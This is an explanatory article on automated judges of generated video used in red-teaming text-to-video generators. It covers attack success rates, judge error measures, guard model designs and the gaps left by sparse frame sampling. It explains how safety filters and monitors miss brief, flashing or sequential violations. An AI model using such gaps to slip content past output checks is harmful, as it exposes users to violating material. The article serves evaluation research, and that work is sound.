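# How reliable are automated judges of generated video?

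## What is an automated judge, and what does an attack success rate count?

An automated judge is a model or classifier used in an evaluation to decide whether a generated video violates a content policy. The policy is a set of written rules about what counts as a violation, such as explicit sexual material, gore, or a real person's likeness used without consent. Companies that offer text-to-video generators, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a short clip, publish such policies and build safeguards to enforce them. Researchers test those safeguards by sending prompts meant to draw out forbidden material, a practice called red teaming. An attempt to get past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

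The main result of such a test is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the study counts as producing a violating output. A judge usually does the counting, so its mistakes directly affect the rate. Many judges are vision-language models (VLMs), general models that take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a common choice. Others are guard models, which developers train specifically to label content against a safety policy.

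### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a researcher tests whether a service will produce graphic violence that its policy forbids. A text filter may check the prompt first. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early safety benchmark for video generators, describes filters that look for prohibited words, or for text close to those words in the numerical space where a model represents meaning. If the prompt passes, the generator renders a clip, which a second filter may inspect before the user gets it. Of the four generators that Miao and colleagues tested first, Pika filtered only prompts, Gen2 only videos, Stable Video Diffusion both, and Open-Sora neither.

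OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a fuller commercial version. Classifiers screened the prompt, and a flagged prompt produced no video. After generation, further classifiers and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" checked the result, working from video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. OpenAI had trained the monitor, a multimodal model, to reason about its content policies. (The past tense is deliberate: a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the Sora product as unavailable since April 26, 2026.)

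The judge evaluates only the clips that get through all this and reach the researcher. It typically receives a few still frames and a definition of the violation, and returns a verdict or a score. The researcher records the result and moves on to the next prompt.

Users outside the service may need care to tell whether a failed attempt was blocked at the prompt or at the output. For Google's Veo generator, Google Cloud documents that an error message about the prompt means the input triggered a safety filter, while receiving fewer videos than requested means a filter blocked some of the output. A study that logs only the videos it received omits every attempt blocked at the prompt.

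Judges and output filters are easy to confuse because they can run on the same technology. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a multimodal safety model to check finished images against policy, as a researcher's judge does. But a filter's mistakes expose users to violations or deny them harmless clips, while a judge's mistakes make the numbers in a paper wrong. OpenAI measured both kinds of filter mistake for Sora 2. For violence and gore, the filters blocked 95.1% of unsafe outputs and let through 97.0% of benign ones. These results are for OpenAI's filters on OpenAI's test prompts, so they don't establish the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge that a university group has set up with its own instructions. The judge's task may also be harder, since it has to grade the outputs that the filter failed to stop.

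Unlike judges, detectors of AI-made video establish where a video came from. OpenAI attached origin metadata and a visible moving watermark to Sora videos, and kept internal tools for recognising its own products' output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the SynthID watermark separately from the production filters. A detector should flag a generated clip of a sleeping dog, but a judge should not, because the content is harmless.

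People searching the literature are most likely to confuse judges of generated video with judges of text about video. Some benchmarks with "video" and "safety" in their titles test models that watch a video and answer questions about it in text, and their judges grade the text. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of these. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of model. GPT-4o graded generated videos by looking at ten frames per clip, and graded text answers with the help of detailed descriptions of the videos. Its agreement with human annotators was 86% for generated videos and 88% for text answers. These figures measure different skills, so evidence about judges of text may not carry over to judges of video.

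### Why people do not label everything

People could do the judge's work, and they have to when the judge itself is being tested, but the number of videos makes this difficult. Miao and colleagues assembled 4,400 prompts and generated four videos from each, or up to 17,600 videos per generator. They wanted at least three volunteers per video, so covering one generator completely would take at least 52,800 viewings, and their first round of tests had four generators.

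Much of the material is also unpleasant to watch. The 60 volunteers had to be adults in good physical and mental health, without heart disease or a tendency to faint at the sight of blood. The researchers showed them examples beforehand, let them withdraw at any time without penalty, and gave them a ten-minute break after every twenty minutes of viewing. These sensible precautions make human labelling even slower.

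Researchers commonly have people label a sample, check a judge against those labels, and then let the judge label the rest. Liu and colleagues had forty participants label 1,132 answers, then used their chosen judge to label about 54,000 answers from 24 models on a benchmark of 2,264 items. Developers also rely on automation. Google DeepMind describes automated red teaming "at scale" as a complement to its human testers.

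The human sample supplies the reference labels, which are treated as correct when someone tests a judge. Each label is usually a majority vote. Every accuracy figure for a judge measures how often the judge agrees with these labels, so any doubt about the labels also applies to the figure.

### What the rate counts

In its simplest form the definition is a fraction:

ASR = attempts the judge calls violations ÷ attempts made

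The top of that fraction is a count of verdicts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about attacks on text models, distinguishes the true criterion of success, *s*, from the judge, *J*. Studies tend to conflate the two. Where a company policy governs, *s* amounts to an expert's ruling on whether the output breaks it. *J* stands in for *s* because it isn't practical to get an expert's ruling on every output. An experiment therefore yields the rate according to *J*, while the researcher wants the rate according to *s*, which is the true violation rate. Reference labels give the closest available approximation to it.

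The denominator of an attack success rate is also ambiguous, because "attempts" can mean all the prompts or only those that yielded a video. Two papers on attacks count all the prompts. In *Two Frames Matter* (2026), which used 700 prompts, an attempt succeeds only if the service's filter accepts the prompt and GPT-4o then judges the video unsafe. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) counts any attempt that the filter blocks as a failure. Blocked prompts therefore lower the rate in both papers.

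The same verdicts can rank two generators in opposite orders, depending on whether the rate covers all prompts or only those the generator didn't refuse. Potter and colleagues report how often generators failed to refuse the same 780 prompts and how often they produced harmful content. Amazon's Nova Reel failed to refuse 37% of the time and produced harmful content 10% of the time, while Luma's figures were 75% and 17%. Across all prompts, Nova Reel looks clearly safer. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the rate among unrefused prompts, which is about 27% for Nova Reel and about 23% for Luma, so Luma looks safer by that measure.

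Both denominators are valid. The rate over all prompts describes the whole service, including its filters, and is the better guide to what a determined user would get out of it. The rate over returned videos describes only what gets past the filters. Readers can convert between the two if a paper reports both rates or the counts. If it reports an ASR without its denominator, they have to guess which rate it is.

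A low attack success rate can also have nothing to do with safeguards. Potter and colleagues tested plainly harmful prompts and prompts that looked benign but had a harmful intent. Luma let through 92% of the benign-looking prompts, against 58% of the plainly harmful ones, but produced harmful content from fewer of them (14% against 19%). The researchers attribute such lower rates to limits in what the generators could render, not to better safety.

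The attack success rate also depends on how a study counts multiple tries. When a service returns several videos per prompt, a study may score each video separately, or it may count the prompt as a success if any of its videos violates the policy. If each video had an independent 10% chance of violating the policy, four videos per prompt would give a rate of 10% under the first rule and 34% under the second (1 − 0.9⁴). Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks on a text model that reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second on a single response. They call this an apples-to-oranges comparison, and even a flawless judge would not make the two rates comparable.

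### A worked example

Suppose an imperfect judge labels 1,000 generated videos, one from each of 1,000 prompts, with nothing blocked. According to the reference labels, 100 of the videos violate the policy. The judge correctly flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 acceptable videos.

| | Violates policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says violation | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Judge says acceptable | 10 | 855 | 865 |
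| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures of a judge all come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | Violating videos ÷ all videos | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Reported ASR | Flagged videos ÷ all videos | 135/1,000 = 13.5% |
| Recall | Violations flagged ÷ all violations | 90/100 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | Violations missed ÷ all violations | 10/100 = 10% |
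| False-positive rate | Acceptable videos flagged ÷ all acceptable videos | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 90/135 = 67% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.77 |
| Agreement (accuracy) | Verdicts that match the label ÷ all videos | 945/1,000 = 94.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | 0.74 |

This judge agrees with the labels 94.5% of the time, but it reports an attack success rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%. That overstates the rate by more than a third, and one in three of the judge's flags is wrong. The error arises because acceptable videos outnumber violations nine to one. In a set of 1,000 videos, a 5% error rate on the 900 acceptable ones produces 45 false alarms, and only 10 missed violations offset them. The same judge would be off by a different amount if the share of violating videos were different.

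The choice of denominator can hide the judge's errors. Suppose the 1,000 videos came from 1,250 prompts, of which the filters blocked 250. The ASR over all prompts would be 10.8%, while the true rate over all prompts would be 8%. This error is easy to miss because 10.8% is close to 10%, the share of returned videos that truly violate the policy.

Agreement overstates how good a judge is whenever one kind of video dominates. A judge that called every video acceptable would agree with 90% of the labels in the example but catch no violations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Here the judge flags 13.5% of videos and the labels mark 10%, so two labellers working at random at those rates would both say "violation" 1.35% of the time and both say "acceptable" 77.85% of the time, for a total of 79.2%. Kappa is the judge's agreement above chance divided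 by the maximum possible agreement above chance. That is (94.5 − 79.2) ÷ (100 − 79.2), or about 0.74, compared with zero for the judge that calls every video acceptable.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge overstates or understates the attack success rate. If the judge's verdicts and the reference labels in the example were swapped, 135 videos would violate the policy and the judge would flag 100. The judge would then understate the rate, but agreement and kappa would stay the same.

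Some studies report a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It is about 0.75 in the example. A judge can correlate well with people and still get the share of unsafe videos wrong, or even rank the generators in the wrong order. For violent content, Miao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4 and their volunteers, which they consider high. But GPT-4 put the share of unsafe videos at 54.3% for Pika and 63.6% for Gen2. The volunteers put it at 65.6% for Pika and 55.2% for Gen2, so they disagreed with GPT-4 about which generator is worse.

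The most useful figures for estimating an attack success rate are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. Liu and colleagues show why with two judges of text answers, a simple keyword matcher and the guard model HarmBench. The two agreed with the human majority almost equally often, 76.5% and 77.1% of the time. But the keyword matcher wrongly flagged 46.4% of acceptable answers and missed 0.7% of harmful ones, while HarmBench wrongly flagged 2.7% and missed 43.0%. These figures imply that about half of the answers were harmful, in which case the keyword matcher would report an attack success rate of roughly 73% and HarmBench roughly 30%.

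## How does a judge turn a video into a verdict?

Every automated judge reduces a clip to a set of images, compares them with a statement of what the policy forbids, and produces a number or a word. A threshold then turns that result into "violation" or "acceptable". Judges differ in who wrote the statement and who set the threshold, which helps explain why two judges can make opposite mistakes on the same videos.

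An image classifier's developers decide what content is forbidden when they train it. With a general model such as GPT-4o, the researcher defines forbidden content in a prompt. Guard models combine the two approaches, since training shapes what they flag but many also accept a written policy.

### Image classifiers run on single frames

The simplest judges treat a video as a set of still images. The researcher extracts some frames, runs an image classifier on each and combines the results.

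A nudity detector such as NudeNet draws boxes around the body parts it finds. Each box has a label, which distinguishes exposed parts from covered ones, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The output doesn't include a verdict on whether the image breaks a policy. In practice, the researcher sets that policy by choosing which labels count and how high the confidence must be. NudeNet also labels bare feet and bare male chests as exposed, so a study that counts every "exposed" label will report far more nudity than one that counts only exposed genitals and female breasts.

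Other classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images so that similar images lie close together. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, places pictures and phrases in the same space, so software can measure how closely a picture matches a phrase. The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares each image's CLIP embedding with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, and flags the image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. The stored concepts are sexual, so a study that used this checker to count gore would find very little, even in gory videos.

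Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, covers a wider range of content. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend or distress a viewer. Q16 was trained on images that people had rated on moral grounds, and it learned two reference points in the embedding space, one for inappropriate images and one for the rest. It assigns a new image to the nearer point. Its output is a yes or no without a category, and it reflects the raters' sense of what is inappropriate, which may differ from the policy of the company under test.

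None of these classifiers takes a written policy or the user's prompt as input, so neither can affect the verdict. They also need little compute, and they give the same frame the same score every time. But a researcher can't give them a policy that permits nudity in a medical setting.

Frame scores must then be combined into one verdict per video. A common method is the any-frame rule, which calls the whole video a violation if the judge flags any sampled frame. In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to guard models that accept only images, to compare them with their own video model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, using 16 evenly spaced frames per video. Both papers call this a "union" of the frame verdicts.

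The rule for combining frame scores can decide the verdict. Suppose a classifier gives one frame a score of 0.8 and the other fifteen 0.1 each, and the threshold is 0.5. The any-frame rule calls the clip a violation, while averaging the scores gives 0.14, which makes the clip acceptable. The any-frame rule fits a policy that prohibits even one second of explicit material, but it gets stricter as more frames are sampled, even at the same threshold. Adding frames to those already sampled can turn an acceptable clip into a violation but never the reverse.

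### General models with written instructions

A VLM can apply any policy a researcher can write down. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o this way to test five generators that animate a starting image according to a text prompt. Its 392 image-prompt pairs cover ten categories: violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activities, animal cruelty, misinformation, copyright, privacy, and sensitive portrayals of celebrities and politicians. GPT-4o receives several frames from each video and written instructions, then returns an "unsafety" score. Ma and colleagues chose a VLM because they think the task takes common sense as well as perception. That is plausible for a category like misinformation, which a nudity detector cannot represent.

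The verdict depends largely on the instructions given to the model. *VideoEraser* (2025), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from video generators, reprints a template from Miao and colleagues, whose benchmark Ma and colleagues draw on. The template presents the frames as coming from a video that someone wants to upload. It then defines unsafe content and includes the prompt behind the video, but the model must judge only the frames. The template also sets out a scale from 0% (entirely safe) to 100% (an unambiguous match with the definition) in steps of 20. Finally, the model must answer yes or no and give two percentages, one for how far the frames meet the definition and one for how far they don't.

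A researcher can either accept the model's yes or no or choose a cut-off on the percentage scale. Accepting the yes or no leaves the threshold to the model, because the template never states the percentage at which "yes" begins. On the scale, 60% means that the frames partially meet the definition but may be ambiguous, and 40% means that they are mostly safe but open to an unsafe reading. A cut-off of 50% therefore counts clips scored 60% as violations, while a cut-off of 70% leaves them out. If many clips score around 60%, the choice of cut-off could change the attack success rate a good deal, even with the same videos and judge.

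Instead of choosing a round number, Liu and colleagues calibrated the threshold to human decisions. Their judge rated text answers about videos, and they applied the threshold to its confidence in each rating. The same procedure would work for a judge of generated video if people had labelled a sample of the clips.

SafeGen-Bench uses no threshold in its main results. Ma and colleagues average the scores, which gives 44.5 for the generator CogVideoX and 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo. An average of 44.5 doesn't mean that 44.5% of the clips were violations. It could come from a generator whose clips are nearly all ambiguous, or from one that produces blatant violations a little under half the time and harmless clips otherwise. Those two generators would pose different problems for a company, and the average doesn't show which one it has.

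For evidence that the scores are valid, Ma and colleagues rely on earlier research by Miao and colleagues, who found that GPT's safety ratings correlate highly with people's. This support is weaker than it sounds because Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with volunteers in twelve categories, while SafeGen-Bench uses GPT-4o, ten categories of its own, and videos that start from an image. A judge validated under one set of definitions could easily be too strict or too lenient under another. A high correlation also doesn't rule out scores that are consistently too high or too low.

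### Guard models that take a policy

Chen and colleagues built SafeWatch, a guard model that checks a video against each policy in a supplied list. They wanted to fix several weaknesses of prompting a general model with a long rulebook, including slow answers, vague explanations and a tendency to weigh policies by their position in the list.

A judge first chooses which frames to examine. Many systems sample at regular intervals, which can miss a brief incident, while examining every frame wastes computation on near-duplicates. SafeWatch instead uses a small network to cut the video into events, stretches in which any unsafe behaviour stays much the same, and takes one frame from each. Chen and colleagues found that one frame per event was enough. The verdict then depends on where the network makes its cuts. If it merges a short violent act with the harmless scene around it, the single frame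 may well come from the harmless part.

SafeWatch then encodes the policies, turning their text into the numbers the model computes with. A standard language model processes a list of policies in sequence, and Chen and colleagues warn that those near the end may receive disproportionate weight. SafeWatch encodes each policy separately, so the numbers for the violence policy can depend on its own text, the question and the video, but not on the other policies' text. Every policy also gets the same position marker, so none counts as first or last, and shuffling the list shouldn't change the verdict. Separate encoding also saves computation. With six policies of equal length, it removes about five-sixths of the comparisons between pieces of policy text.

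The third step discards most of the picture. The model handles images as tokens, small units that each represent part of a frame, and the InternVL2 model on which SafeWatch builds needs 256 of them per frame. Chen and colleagues reasoned that only a few of these matter for any one policy. SafeWatch therefore gives each token a relevance score for each policy:

relevance of token *j* to policy *i* = match between *i* and *j* ÷ sum of the matches between *j* and every policy

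The "match" is the model's attention score, which measures how strongly it links two pieces of its input. Suppose a token showing a knife has a match of 6 with the violence policy, 3 with illegal activities and 1 with sexual content. Its relevance to violence is then 6 out of 10, or 0.6. SafeWatch averages these scores over the whole video to decide how many tokens each policy should get. It then keeps the most relevant tokens and drops the rest. Chen and colleagues tested dropping up to 90% of the tokens and found little loss.

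Under the formula, each token's relevance scores add up to one across the policies, so even a video of a sleeping dog has a "most relevant" policy, and a high score alone doesn't establish a violation. The scores also depend on which policies are in the list. Adding a policy on weapons would lower the knife's relevance to violence and could change which parts of the picture are kept for the violence policy. SafeWatch is designed to keep the order of the policies from affecting the verdict, but adding or removing a policy may still change the verdicts on the others.

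Finally, the model describes the video, noting anything potentially unsafe, gives a yes or no for each policy, and explains each violation. One clip can violate several policies. The standard procedure has no setting for strictness, because the yes or no is part of the generated text and training has in effect set the threshold. Chen and colleagues adjusted that threshold in their last round of training, which they designed partly to reduce false alarms in categories that the model confused, such as abuse and violence. A researcher who wants a stricter SafeWatch has to rewrite the policy or retrain the model.

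The training labels matter for the same reason. SafeWatch was trained on two million videos that AI models had labelled. One model proposed a label, others supported or opposed it, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o decided whether they had reached a consensus. People checked samples from each batch. For *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) reviewed a random selection from this dataset and found several wrong labels. They estimated which training videos helped or harmed a model's predictions on a validation set, and kept 48,000 videos for their own guard model. The validation videos came from the same project as the training videos, so this filtering would remove labels that clash with the project's standard but wouldn't correct the standard itself.

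### Guard models that reason before they answer

Two guard models from 2026 write out their reasoning before the verdict, at least for some videos. Nahin and colleagues' SafeLens does so only for hard cases. It samples at most one frame per second and passes the frames and the policy text to a small VLM. A probe, a very lightweight classifier attached to the VLM's internal numbers, then assigns probabilities to seven classes: sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activities, extremism and safe.

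If the most probable class reaches 0.9, SafeLens returns it. Otherwise a second model writes a caption for each frame. SafeLens adds the captions and the probe's probabilities to the policy text, and the VLM reasons over this before it names a class. On the test videos, the probe took about 0.04 seconds and the slow stage about 5 seconds. The whole system averaged 1.76 seconds, which suggests that roughly a third of the videos went through the slow stage.

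The 0.9 threshold sets how confident the probe must be for a video to skip the slow stage. It doesn't directly affect how bad a video must be to count as a violation. A clip that the probe rates 85% likely to be safe goes to the slow stage, and so does one that it rates 85% likely to be violent. Raising the threshold sends more clips to the slow stage, but this changes the attack success rate only if the two stages disagree. They did disagree in the tests by Nahin and colleagues, where the slow stage was better than the probe at recognising four of the six unsafe classes but also wrongly flagged more of the safe videos.

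SafeLens also returns only one class per video, while SafeWatch returns a result for each policy. A single class can lead to errors in a study that counts an attempt as successful only when the video breaks the targeted policy. SafeLens might label a clip with both sexual content and violence as "violence", and a study of sexual content would then record a failure.

GuardReasoner-Omni, the model from Zhu and colleagues, handles text, images, video and audio, and always reasons before giving a verdict. It assesses exchanges between a user and an AI system, so it gives one verdict on whether the user's request is harmful and another on whether the system's response is. Zhu and colleagues object to judging video frame by frame because some violations are only apparent from the order of the actions. Their example is a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, where each frame could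 look harmless on its own.

Training had two stages. A much larger model first wrote sample reasoning for GuardReasoner-Omni to imitate. Zhu and colleagues then ran the resulting model several times on each training example and kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. That such examples existed is a useful warning, since it means that a judge of this type can give different verdicts on the same input. On these hard cases, they rewarded the model according to a simple formula:

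reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty)

The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the two verdicts adds half a point of accuracy if correct. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are correct, which encourages short answers in those cases without discouraging longer reasoning in others. The average answer shrank from about 280 tokens to about 177.

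Anyone who uses GuardReasoner-Omni to judge generated video has to decide which verdict to count. The verdict on the response is the natural choice, because the video is the generator's response to the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested that verdict only on text, images and audio, so their results don't validate it for video. In their video tests, the clip was part of the request, sometimes together with text.

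It is still unclear whether written reasoning improves verdicts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared a text-moderation guard with and without written reasoning, keeping the base model and training data the same, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The result also may not apply to video, because following events in a video is a different task from moderating a short text. SafeLens doesn't answer the question either, because its slow stage receives captions and probabilities that the probe doesn't. The difference in their verdicts could come from those inputs rather than from the reasoning.

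The written explanations may not describe how the model arrived at its verdict. For both GuardReasoner-Omni and SafeLens, the larger model that wrote the sample reasoning already had the correct label, so the guard models learned from arguments written to reach a known answer. An explanation can still help a person check a verdict, for example if it mentions a weapon that the person can see isn't in the video.

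### Policy wording, policy order and the user's prompt

When a judge takes a written policy, small differences in wording can change its verdict. *VPA-Guard* (2026), which includes a benchmark for image-to-video generators, counts a video as violent when it "shows, encourages, or clearly implies a violent act". A clip that ends with a raised knife could qualify under "clearly implies", but not under a policy that requires visible injury. Ma and colleagues give a person holding up a phone with an Apple logo as an example of copyright and trademark infringement, though many people would consider such a clip ordinary. A judge that flags it may be applying the definition correctly, but the resulting rate of flagged videos would still surprise a reader who had seen only the category's name.

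A good judge should change its verdict when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Chen and colleagues tested for both by shuffling and rephrasing the policies in one test and declaring one previously forbidden subcategory safe in another. A judge that ignored the policy and relied on its training could do well on the first test, but it should fail the second on videos from the newly permitted subcategory. Zhu and colleagues describe adapting to different policies as an unsolved problem for their own model, because platforms and cultures set different limits, and borderline videos allowed under one policy may be forbidden under another.

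The order of policies matters mainly for general models that receive a whole rulebook in one prompt. The template from Miao and colleagues avoids the problem by giving one definition at a time, but checking a video against ten categories then takes ten calls. Shuffling the list for each video takes only one call. It doesn't remove the effect, but it stops the same policy from benefiting every time.

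The choice that bears most directly on tests of safeguards is whether the judge receives the user's prompt. Image classifiers never do, and SafeWatch and SafeLens work from the video and the policy. The template from Miao and colleagues includes the prompt to help the judge understand the video, and the judge sometimes needs it. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a fabricated video of two presidential candidates hugging. A judge that doesn't recognise the candidates has no reason to flag the video unless the prompt names them.

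But the prompt can also lead the judge to grade the request instead of the result. Ma and colleagues give the example of a starting image of hands next to a knife. With one prompt the hands chop vegetables, and with another the person uses the knife for self-harm. If the generator responds to the second prompt by showing the hands resting on the table, the video is harmless and the attempt has failed. A judge that has read the prompt might flag the video anyway, which is presumably why the template includes an instruction to base the evaluation on the frames.

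## What does a judge miss when it sees only sampled frames?

A four-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 96 frames. The GPT-4 judge that Miao and colleagues used received one frame per second, or about four of the 96. Anything that began and ended between two of those frames was missing from the judge's input. Other violations depend on speed, order or sound, which a few still frames convey poorly or not at all.

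### Short events between frames

The chance of missing a short event follows from the spacing of the frames. Suppose the judge receives a frame every *s* seconds, and a violation lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *s*. The violation starts at a random moment between two sampled frames. A frame catches it only if the next sample arrives before it ends, which means that it must start within the last *d* seconds of the gap. That happens with probability *d*/*s*, so:

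chance of missing the event = 1 − *d*/*s*

A judge that sees one frame every 0.8 seconds misses a 0.2-second event (about five frames at 24 frames per second) 75% of the time.

| Length of event | Missed at 0.5 s spacing | Missed at 0.8 s spacing | Missed at 1 s spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 80% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 s | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 s | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 s | 0% | 0% | 20% |

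These figures hold only if the judge recognises the violation in every frame that shows it. If it recognises the violation in only 90% of those frames, it catches the 0.2-second event 22.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.9) when frames are sampled 0.8 seconds apart.

Many studies fix the number of frames instead of the spacing between them. Ten evenly spaced frames are about 0.5 seconds apart in a five-second clip and about 1 second apart in a ten-second clip. The same judge would miss 60% of 0.2-second events in the five-second clips and 80% in the ten-second clips, so a generator that makes ten-second clips would look safer just because its videos are longer.

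Running the judge again on the same frames won't reveal an event that they don't show. Shifting the sampling times at random would give each run a new chance to include the event. SafeWatch samples by event, which avoids fixed sampling times but relies on a network to detect changes.

Miao and colleagues gave two reasons for sampling one frame per second. The generators they tested produced only gradual changes from frame to frame, and GPT-4's ratings correlated well with those of volunteers who had watched the full videos. Their argument was reasonable for the three- and four-second clips that three of their four generators made in 2024, but it is weak for a generator that can cut between shots, because one cut can introduce new content and the next can remove it within the same second.

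### Rapid flashing

Flashing video can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and the danger depends on how fast the picture changes. *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), a recommendation from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, gives the accepted limit for television. It defines a flash as a pair of opposing changes in brightness, such as dark to bright and back. A flash is potentially harmful if the darker image is below 160 candelas per square metre and the two images differ by at least 20, which is a tenth of the brightness the guidance assumes for white on a standard screen. Changes to or from a saturated red are potentially harmful at any brightness.

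The guideline allows up to three flashes in a row. A longer sequence breaks it when there are more than three flashes within any one second and the flashing areas cover more than a quarter of the screen. The same limit applies to fast cuts that make parts of the screen flash. W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, also sets a limit of three flashes per second in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*, with its own measures of brightness and area. W3C recommends testing short clips that might loop while they are looping, which matters for clips only a few seconds long.

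A judge that sees one frame per second can't tell whether a video exceeds this limit. If the whole screen cycles between white and black four times a second, exactly four cycles pass between samples, so the sampled frames are either all white or all black. Two frames per second give the same result, because exactly two cycles pass between samples. If the screen flashes five times a second, two frames per second produce alternating white and black stills, which look like one slow flash per second. Capturing four flashes per second takes at least eight frames per second, one for each bright phase and each dark phase, and more if the bright phases are brief.

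Potter and colleagues included a "physical harm" category for videos that might trigger seizures, and said such effects can't be detected in static frames. But their GPT-4o judge received only ten frames from each clip, as in the other categories. They concluded that every generator they tested was unsafe in this category. The judge may have relied on indirect signs, such as a visible strobe light, or on the user's prompt, which it also received. Two researchers reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 77.1% of those on physical harm, compared with about 86% overall. The 77.1% is imprecise because the sample held 435 verdicts across 13 categories, or roughly 33 per category.

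A vision-language model is the wrong tool for detecting flashing. Software can measure the brightness of every frame and count the changes, and both the ITU and W3C mention automatic tools that help with such checks. A study could use one of these tools for flashing and its general judge for everything else.

### How extra frames add false alarms

Closer sampling catches more short events, but under the any-frame rule it also makes the judge flag more acceptable videos. Let *f* be the chance that the judge wrongly flags a single acceptable frame. It correctly passes that frame with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors on different frames are independent, it passes all *n* frames with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

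false-positive rate for the whole video = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A false-positive rate of 1% per frame becomes 9.6% over ten frames and 18.2% over twenty.

| False-positive rate per frame | 10 frames | 16 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 56.0% | 64.2% |

If a judge flags a video whenever it flags any one of ten frames, it can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of acceptable frames if it is to wrongly flag no more than 5% of acceptable videos. A classifier's error rate on still images is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on video unless the number of frames is known. *Two Frames Matter* scores success by this any-frame rule, taking one frame every half second from five-second videos.

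The independence assumption makes these figures too high for most real clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so whatever misleads the judge in one, such as beige clothing that resembles skin, probably misleads it in the next. If all ten frames were effectively identical, the judge would get them all right or all wrong, and the rate for the video would stay at 1%. A clip made of three distinct shots, with near-identical frames inside each, behaves roughly like three independent frames, which gives 3.0%. With ten frames and a 1% error rate per frame, the true rate for the video should usually fall between 1% and 9.6%, and it will be higher for a clip with many cuts than for a single steady shot. Researchers can measure the rate directly by running the whole procedure on videos that people have labelled acceptable.

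One possible remedy is to require at least two flagged frames. With ten frames and independent errors at a rate of 1% per frame, this cuts the false-positive rate from 9.6% to 0.4%. It helps much less when errors are correlated, because a clip that causes an error in one frame tends to cause errors in others. It also makes the judge miss any event too short to appear in two sampled frames, including the 0.2-second event above.

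The any-frame rule does help with long violations. A judge that recognises a violation in only 70% of the frames that show it would catch 97.3% of violations that span three frames, again assuming independent errors. Correlation between errors weakens this benefit too. If a dark scene makes a violation hard to recognise in one frame, it will probably be hard to recognise in the next.

### Violations that exist only in sequence

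Some videos break a policy even though every frame in them is acceptable. Miao and colleagues call this temporal risk and divide it into three types:

- **Sequential action:** frames taken from an action look harmless, but the continuous action is not.
- **Dynamic variation:** a subject gradually turns into something else, and the transformation reveals the unsafe content.
- **Coherent contextual:** unsafe meaning comes from elements that appear one after another, as with harmful subtitles.

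In one example, a billboard in Times Square shows two letters and then two more, which together spell an obscenity. In another, a benevolent god becomes a vengeful demon. A picture of the demon alone would be unremarkable in a fantasy film, and any offence comes from seeing that the demon used to be the god.

The any-frame rule can't detect such violations however many frames it uses, because even a perfect image classifier would correctly pass each frame of the billboard, and the rule would then pass the video. A vision-language model that receives the frames together and in order can in principle detect the violation, but only if its sample includes every part needed to recognize it.

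Catching both pairs of letters is harder than catching a single event. Suppose the billboard shows each pair for *d* seconds, one right after the other, and the judge receives a frame every *s* seconds. When *d* is between half of *s* and *s*, the chance that the sample includes both pairs is 2*d*/*s* − 1. With one frame per second and each pair on screen for 0.75 seconds, the judge has a 75% chance of receiving any given pair but only a 50% chance of receiving both. If each pair lasts half a second, the sample includes only one of them, so the judge never receives the full word.

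In the tests by Miao and colleagues, GPT-4 saw only sparsely sampled frames but still marked 81.3% of Pika's clips in the temporal violations category as unsafe, compared with 90.6% for volunteers. But GPT-4 also had the prompt, which for the billboard spells out both halves of the word. It was told to judge only the frames, and the comparison doesn't show how closely it followed that instruction. Repeating the test without the prompt would help show whether GPT-4 recognized the violations from the frames or from the prompt.

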